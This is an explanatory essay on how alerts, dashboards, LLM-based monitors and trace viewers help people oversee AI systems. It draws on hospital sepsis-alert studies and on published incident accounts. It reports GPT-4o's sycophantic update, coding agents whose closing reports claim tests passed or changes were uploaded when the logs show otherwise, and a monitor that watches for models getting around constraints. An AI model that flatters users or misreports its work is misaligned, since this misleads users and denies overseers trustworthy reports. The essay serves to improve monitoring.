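Some of the best evidence on AI alerts for rare events comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

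Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Many of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged were already getting treatment. Wong, Otles and colleagues found only 183 whom the model identified and who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert, a better measure of what the alerts added than the 12% precision.

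Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The Michigan researchers also attributed the disagreement to the differing definitions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them calls Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

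A model's measured performance depends on how the event it predicts is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one version of Epic's newer model against three definitions in 198,494 hospital visits. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is chance. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, the AUROC was 0.94 and the precision 6.8%. Under the definition common in research, with thresholds chosen by the same method, the AUROC was 0.89 and the precision 11.4%. Precision was higher because the research definition counted more than twice as many patients as septic. A team that monitors AI agents has the same problem if its members have never agreed on what makes a run "bad".

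Epic released a second version in 2022 that adopted the research definition, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and let hospitals tune the model on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, precision rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. This is a real improvement, although the alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

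Two of the four systems show how the base rate affects precision. The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Oregon still had the higher precision, 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with far too many alerts or far too few.

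Alert load can also jump even if the model hasn't changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many. An AI company could see a similar jump after giving its agents a new kind of task, so it should expect to reset its alert thresholds when the work changes.

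Repeated alerts about the same patient are a further problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. A team overseeing an agent that works for days should likewise measure precision per alert as well as per run.

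Wong, Currey and colleagues found that muting further alerts for eight hours after the first cut the number of alerts substantially. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same thing, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Their study covers one hospital network and a version of the model without local tuning, so the drop may be different elsewhere. The same problem could occur with agents, where a harmless oddity in the first hour could mute an alert about a stolen password in the third. Muting only repeats of the same event is safer because alerts about new kinds of events still get through.

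### When AI systems read the alerts first

AI companies now use language models both to raise alerts and to investigate them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built after pausing internal use of a model that worked for very long periods. The monitor reads the whole run as it happens and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

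Reading the whole run makes sense under the threshold rule because weak clues can together justify an alert that no single one would. If clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so twenty actions that are each 1.5 times as common in bad runs give a combined ratio of about 3,300. Real clues overlap, so the true ratio would be lower.

Sending the alert to the user spreads the work over many people and reaches someone who knows what the task was. But that person also wants the task finished, which is a reason to dismiss the alert. A team that copies this design should log every "continue" and have someone else review a sample.

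To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. More importantly, replaying known failures measures misses but not the false-alarm rate on ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. It publishes no alert counts with these results, so outsiders can't work out the monitor's precision.

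Security companies sell the second filter from the invented example as AI triage, in which a model sorts alerts before a person sees them. In trials that one vendor, Stellar Cyber, ran with its customers, the software closed 8,047 alerts as false and escalated 1,875 as real, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). The 8,047 made up 64% of its verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts. But the vendor's announcement, Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), applies the same 64% to all 138,475 alerts in the trials, which would mean about 88,600 closures. The two closure figures can't both be right, and only the smaller one was reported as a count.

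The 99.7% agreement rate can also mislead. In the invented example, a program that closed all 2,019 alerts unread would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and catch no attacks. Stellar Cyber's figure is more informative, because its software escalated about 15% of the alerts it judged. A buyer should still ask how many of the closed alerts were real attacks, and whether the people who checked them had already seen the software's verdict. The accuracy of AI triage also depends heavily on what the model can look up. The software company Elastic found that its AI triage was right only about 60% of the time when it had little beyond the current alert and records of earlier investigations.

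Some teams have an AI agent investigate alerts before any person does. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude doing this for failures in the company's build and test systems. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that such agents help smaller teams find root causes and patch faster.

The most detailed figures come from the team behind Kiro, an AI coding tool from Amazon Web Services, so they are a vendor's account of its own product. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* reports about 250 unattended investigations in a typical month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. That is about eight a day, few enough for people to read properly. The agent forms hypotheses about what went wrong, tests them against the logs, and posts a diagnosis in which each claim links to the query behind it. The on-call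 engineer then reads a finished investigation instead of starting one in the middle of the night.

The agent has little opportunity to do damage. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, its unattended sessions have read-only access by default, and only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. Somarouthu openly reports failures. One outdated line in a reference document led to errors in several tickets before a person noticed, and a fault in the system for storing corrections gave later sessions raw ticket comments as if they were lessons. Both problems would repeat the same mistake across many investigations, which is much harder to spot than scattered, unrelated mistakes. Somarouthu doesn't report how many diagnoses were correct, so the account is good evidence of the agent's speed but weaker evidence of its reliability.

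Boris Tane proposes that agents should also fix what they can and page a person only when they are stuck. Replying in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein grants that this will often work, but he worries about incidents in which the agent doesn't detect that it is stuck. It tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again, and people join only after several failed attempts. They must then understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to fight the agent while it keeps trying repairs that fail.

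Hochstein predicts this but offers no case of an on-call agent doing it. The prediction closely follows Bainbridge's argument, because the person takes over late, knowing little about the system's current state. The objection barely applies to Kiro's agent while it can only read and recommend. But Somarouthu writes that the agent increasingly drafts fixes, which a person must review, and AWS promotes combining Kiro with another agent to turn findings into deployed fixes. A team that allows repairs could limit the agent to one reversible attempt and page a person if it fails.

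## Choosing what a dashboard shows

Alerts catch only the problems that people thought to monitor. Teams rely on dashboards to notice the rest, such as a slow decline in quality or a fault that affects one group of users. Somebody has to choose which measures the dashboard shows, what time window it covers, how to break the measures down, what to compare them with, and how a viewer gets from a number to the cases behind it. A poor choice can hide a fault that the log recorded.

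### How a total hides a fault

Suppose a company offers an AI system on several platforms, one of which carries 5% of the traffic. After an update, that platform's error rate rises from 1% to 11%, while the others stay at 1%. The overall rate becomes

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 11\% = 1.5\%.$$

Chance alone makes an error rate vary from hour to hour. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

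$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of requests. At a rate of 1%, it is 0.10 percentage points for 10,000 requests and 0.44 points for 500. If the company handles 10,000 requests an hour, the total has therefore risen by 5 standard errors and the platform's own rate by 22.

If chance were the only source of variation, even the total should reveal the fault, because chance almost never produces a rise of 5 standard errors. But real error rates also move because users ask for different things at nine in the morning and at midnight. If this adds a typical variation of 0.4 points, the total will rise by half a point or more in about one ordinary hour in nine, and few people would find such a rise unusual. The platform's own line still jumps by about 17 times its usual variation.

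An overall figure on a dashboard can also improve while the agent gets worse at every kind of task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, and it fails 20% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones, or 10.5% overall. A month later it fails 22% of the hard tasks and 2% of the easy ones, but only a fifth of its tasks are hard because users have started giving it mostly easy work. The dashboard now shows an overall failure rate of 6%.

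Error rates for small groups are noisy, so a dashboard that breaks everything down will show many spikes that are due to chance. For example, five platforms, four models and ten kinds of task make 200 combinations. If each combination averages 50 requests an hour and the true error rate is 1% everywhere, chance alone will produce an hour with at least three errors in one combination, a rate of 6% or more, about 66 times a day. A team could instead show one error rate for each of the 19 platforms, models and kinds of task by default, and let viewers combine them when something looks odd. This would dilute a fault confined to one combination, so it is also worth running a slower check of all 200 in the background, perhaps over a whole day.

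Choosing a time window involves a similar trade-off. If the platform's fault lasted only two hours, the company's total for the day would rise from 1% to 1.04%. Most teams need both hourly and daily charts, because an hourly chart would show the fault but would be too jumpy to reveal a decline of 0.1 percentage points per week.

The viewer also needs something to compare the numbers with. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, point out that engineers can define normal ranges for a machine, though with difficulty, while for a surgical patient such limits are only rough guidance. Whether a reading is too high depends on the stage of the operation and the patient's history and baseline. When analysts monitor organisations, people often disagree about what is abnormal, and those being watched may notice and change their behaviour. AI agents fall between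 the patient and the organisation. A sensible default is to compare each line with its own value at the same hour in previous weeks, but if an error rate rises by 0.1 points a week, each week looks much like the one before. A second, fixed reference, such as the rate when the team approved the current version, would reveal the increase.

### Anthropic's overlapping faults

In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. It runs its models on several kinds of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

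| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Answers contained stray characters, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August | Some requests to three models; share not published | 2 September |
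| A flaw in the software that translates code for the chips sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Confirmed for one model, possible for two others; share not published | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they had failed 11% of the time instead of 1%, as in the invented example, the first fault would have raised Sonnet 4's overall error rate by 0.08 percentage points. That is less than the standard error for 10,000 requests.

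About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some got many more than one bad answer, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Counting affected users would have made the problem look far more serious than measuring the share of requests.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong place. Complaints spiked, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. By then the three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other and looked like random decline.

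Anthropic's evaluations, which are standard sets of test tasks, did not reveal the problem either. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Anthropic also wasn't running these evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the routing went wrong. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, which made it hard to examine the bad answers.

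Anthropic took about three weeks from the first fault to open an investigation, and 30 days to start deploying a fix. It announced on 12 September, on its public status page *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes of the reported problems.

Splitting the data by type of server revealed the first fault, whereas splitting it by model or cloud service would have helped only a little. This suggests that dashboards should split data by the routes a request can take inside the system as well as by categories that customers recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. Marking every change on the time axis of every chart is an easy remedy, but if a company makes dozens of changes a day, every jump will have a mark next to it and the marks will do little to identify the cause.

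Something very similar happened the following spring. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces another month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering, and reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed this after 15 days.
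- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed this after four days.

Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, and their combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own use of the product did not reveal the problems at first, partly because staff were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated experiments also hid the second fault in most of the sessions where Anthropic might have noticed it.

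Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to keep answers short, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. A drop that size is easy to miss. If this means three percentage points, the drop is slightly smaller than the standard error of a test of 200 tasks with a 70% success rate.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ, and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but this kind of measure is promising. The number of files an agent reads before its first edit can change weeks before anyone can prove that the results are worse, and a program can count it without judging quality.

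After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. These would probably have missed the 2026 faults if they tested only the models and the servers behind them, since those faults were in the product built on top.

### The ChatGPT update that tested well

Breaking down a dashboard's measures won't reveal a fault that none of them covers. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

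Evidence about the new model was spread across different groups at OpenAI. The staff who ran offline evaluations, which test a model before release, saw generally good results. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Other researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy.

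OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

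OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agrees, and considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). That judgment relies a little on hindsight, because the testers had not named sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they usually have such doubts, blocking every launch they question would hold back many good updates.

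Even vague unease is a good reason to run a specific check. A tester could have written a few hundred messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions approved of it. OpenAI had a written standard to test against but had not attached a measure to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

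OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It is also adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

### When a measure becomes a target

The A/B test was also a weak check because it relied partly on a measure that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. The update had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. OpenAI's A/B tests count these ratings too, along with users' preferences and usage patterns.

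A small invented model shows why this matters. Suppose a version's approval score $m$ is the sum of how useful it is, $q$, and how much it flatters, $s$:

$$m = q + s.$$

Among versions that nobody has trained on approval, usefulness typically varies by 3 points and flattery by 1, independently of each other. The correlation between approval and usefulness is then

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}} \approx 0.95,$$

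so approval is an excellent guide. Now a company trains the model to raise $m$. If flattery is easier to learn than usefulness, training might raise $s$ by 4 points and lower $q$ by 1. Approval goes up by 3 while the model becomes less useful. The correlation held only as long as nobody was pushing on the score. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the GPT-4o case in roughly these terms, saying the system learned to please the customer immediately instead of helping. OpenAI more cautiously believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted to focusing too much on short-term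 feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how somebody felt about one answer, but not whether they regretted following the advice a week later.

Measures of overseers' own performance can also become unreliable when people are rewarded for meeting them. If a manager rewards responders for closing alerts quickly, the average closing time will fall whether or not anyone reads the alerts. If a hospital sets a target for how rarely radiologists override the head-scan tool, the number of overrides stops being evidence about the tool.

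A team should keep some measures out of both training and bonus schemes. Even these measures gradually become less informative. Once a sycophancy evaluation can block a launch, developers have a reason to adjust the model until it passes, and after enough rounds a pass may mean only that the model handles those questions well. Replacing the questions regularly helps, as does continuing to ask testers for their impressions, which are harder to train against.

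### Displaying the limits a system must stay within

The measures so far all depend on somebody guessing which faults might occur. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) object to designing control rooms this way. Designers typically picked a set of possible events and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. The resulting display isn't made for events that nobody foresaw, and Vicente and Rasmussen consider such events the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

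Their alternative starts from the constraints that a working system obeys. Some come from physical laws, others from the system's purpose or from how its parts connect. In a sealed tank, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out plus whatever the tank has gained. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see the constraints can see that something is wrong, even if no designer anticipated the cause.

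Some constraints on AI systems are equally plain. For example, every head scan the hospital takes should reach the detection tool, and no ordinary request should go to a server set up for very long inputs. The number of violations should be zero, so the viewer doesn't need to know how much the figure usually varies. Anthropic's first fault was nearly invisible in any average of answer quality, but a counter of misrouted requests would have risen from zero to 80 per 10,000 requests to Sonnet 4. That counter is easy to choose in hindsight, but a large system has thousands of constraints, and somebody has to decide which ones to show.

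Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints in an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels. The level above a part explains the part's purpose, and the level below explains how the system achieves that purpose. The table gives their five levels for process plants, with an invented version for the head-scan tool.

| Level | What it describes | For the head-scan tool |
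|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Doctors learn of bleeds in time to treat them |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Scans taken equal scans scored plus scans waiting |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs that the system does | Transfer, scoring and sorting of the queue all work |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | Each server runs the approved version and has spare capacity |
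| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | Which scanner, in which building |

If scans go missing, the second row no longer balances. The safety officer can check the row above to see which patients might suffer, and the rows below to find the job and then the server that failed.

There is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that this approach solves it. Earlier reviews of 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents found that the errors behind them arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. Vicente and Rasmussen call the results of their own first test preliminary. They developed the method for industrial plants, where many of the constraints come from physics. It should transfer well to counts, permissions and spending, where an AI system either stays within a limit or doesn't. Applying it to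 sycophancy is much harder, because a person or another model has to judge each answer, and those judgements reintroduce misses, false alarms and ordinary variation.

### From a number to the cases behind it

Even a well-chosen number only helps the viewer decide where to look. Woods and colleagues compare a computer screen to a keyhole, through which an analyst sees a small sample of a large database without knowing how the sample relates to the rest. They note that most accident investigations reach some version of the finding that all the necessary data was available but nobody could put it together.

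One example of a display that worked is a paper printout. In 1977, astronomers in Ohio were using a radio telescope to search for signals from other civilisations. Every 12 seconds, the computer printed a character in each of 50 columns, one per radio channel, to show how many standard deviations the signal was above the background. Letters stood for numbers above nine. The astronomer Jerry Ehman noticed the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column, where the U meant 30 standard deviations, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. If the computer had printed only a total for all 50 channels, with independent noise in each, the same signal would have reached about four standard deviations.

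The printout compared each channel with its own background, put the channels side by side, and left the individual readings visible. It still needed an expert reader, and Woods and colleagues caution that even experts often miss important patterns in displays like this. In the journal version, Woods, Patterson and Roth state the principle that organisation comes before selection. For a dashboard, grouping related data so that a person can pick out what matters is safer than having the software discard most of it first.

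A viewer should be able to click on a line and see the cases that produced it. In the invented example, the failing platform has 55 errors an hour, about 50 of them from the new fault, while the whole company has 150. Somebody who opens five errors at random from the company total will probably find only one or two that show the fault, compared with four or five from the platform's line. The cases should be a random sample, because the first page of a list sorted by time may all come from one user. The screen should also show how many records are behind each figure and how many are missing, so that viewers don't assume a platform is healthy when its line is low only because records are few or missing.

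Privacy rules can block this route, as they did at Anthropic. Anthropic partly solves this by relying on users who choose to report bad answers, and it says their reports helped it find both sets of faults. These users are not a random sample, and they can report only the problems they notice. When agents work unattended, there may be no user watching, so the viewer has to open the trace of a single run and find the error there.

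## Showing one agent's run so that a reviewer finds the error

The trace of a single run usually shows the agent's plan, its steps and a closing summary that the agent wrote. Reviewers miss many errors on such screens. Some newer designs are quicker and more pleasant to use, but there is little evidence so far that they help reviewers catch more errors.

### What people missed on an ordinary screen

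The most detailed evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with such agents.

Magentic-UI lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions on one side of the screen, and shows the live browser or stored screenshots on the other. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

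| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file | 5 of 10 | Mostly, the agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it |

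In the cart error, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

The agent estimated the aquarium's youth price in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed that, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

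Some participants saw a warning sign but didn't act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another knew that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and sensibly decided that was probably good enough. The counts also measure the person and the agent together, so we can't use them to work out how often reviewers catch an error the agent has made.

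### Three shorter displays

The second study tested that more directly. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to marked-up screenshots, and kept the full trace available.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that led to the evidence.
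- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
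| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification's clear lead may not come from the display itself, because each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart may have come last only because its two errors were harder to spot. Reviewers also spent two minutes longer per answer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra effort may explain some of the gain.

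Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants liked the specification best on average and the full trace least. But when they asked eight of the participants which display would most help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

### A better screen that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if this was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two screens.

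| Measure | Ordinary screen | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the reviewer caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when the reviewer missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

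Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that effects on time and on confidence become comparable. For two separate groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ results with a pooled standard deviation $s$,

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

The term in brackets corrects the effect size, which tends to be too large in small samples. When reviewers missed an error, their confidence differed by 1.18 points between the screens, and the standard deviation was 1.34. That gives an effect size of 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

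The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary screen and the new one. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that reviewers rejected with the ordinary screen and accepted with the new one. Reviewers were also more confident about the errors they missed when they used the new screen.

Twelve participants are too few to settle whether such a screen helps. With 24 wrong answers per screen, the standard error of the difference between the two detection rates is about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true gain or loss of up to about 28 points. Both intervals for time include zero, so the finding that people caught errors faster is tentative. The interval for confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, and it treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most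 twelve people. This effect is also the largest of several that the researchers calculated.

A small study is much better at revealing that a mistake happens at all. If one reviewer in five makes a mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among twelve people is $1-0.8^{12}$, or 93%. One participant making the cart error was enough to show that someone can believe a log when the browser contradicts it.

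The setting may also have hidden a real difference between the screens. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either screen. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. It had visited sensible websites in much the same order as they would have. But a good plan can fail at one step, and a display of the overall process hides that step. The mere presence of evidence could also reassure people. Some accepted a wrong answer because they saw support for every criterion they had thought of, and some didn't open all the screenshots. In the third study, people often checked the parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error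 elsewhere.

Reading every step would avoid this, but participants found the full trace long and repetitive. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggest that displayed reasoning helps only if people can keep up with it and understand it. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching back and forth between the agent's text and its browser while watching live, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

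Reviewers therefore look for shortcuts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on the agent's plan when they reviewed finished work, as if it were a faithful record of what the agent had done. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning.

Reviewers also use passing tests as a shortcut. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

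The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their earlier solutions had performed. Their confidence hardly changed. People caught half the silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visibly failed check, but only one of eleven when a correct task came between the two. Those groups were small, with twelve and six people, but a display that shows only passed checks probably does little to keep a reviewer alert.

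### What agents leave out of their own summaries

The shortest account of a run is the agent's closing report, and a busy developer may read nothing else. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with session logs, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

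A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is unavoidable. But the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed the agent's code than when the developer didn't. A reviewer therefore can't treat a report that omits many actions as a warning sign.

Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. According to one, all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no upload.

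Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. If so, summaries mislead most when reviewers most need them. They measured the resemblance as

$$C(R,P) - C(R,L),$$

where $C(R,X)$ is the share of the report's sequence of action types that also appears, in the same order, in the plan $P$ or the log $L$. Part of the result follows from this definition. When the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be above zero. It can only become positive once the agent departs from the plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about how agents write than it first appears.

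### Viewers that make a trace easier to search

Other designers keep the whole trace and make it easier to navigate. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer that visually separates reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each part of the run took. Eight participants answered questions about two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent software's own viewer. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the software's own viewer. One person scored only 50% with the software's own viewer, and without that score the average for that viewer would have been about 84%.

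The quiz questions were about particular facts, such as what the agent had produced or how long something took, and the quiz included hints about where to look. A reviewer searching for an unknown error has neither a question nor a hint. The speed gain is useful for someone who already suspects a problem, but the study doesn't measure whether people notice one.

VibeTrace, the viewer in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws the run as a graph, marks errors in red and lets the user start a new branch from any chosen step. In one example, a user opened the marked errors and found that the agent needed permission to write files. Branching could also help the developers in Dhanorkar's study, one of whom found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction and had to start again. But red marks work best when a step visibly fails. In the Magentic-UI example, the log recorded a success even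 though an item was missing from the cart, so a viewer would have had no error to mark.

### Reviewers who end up redoing the work

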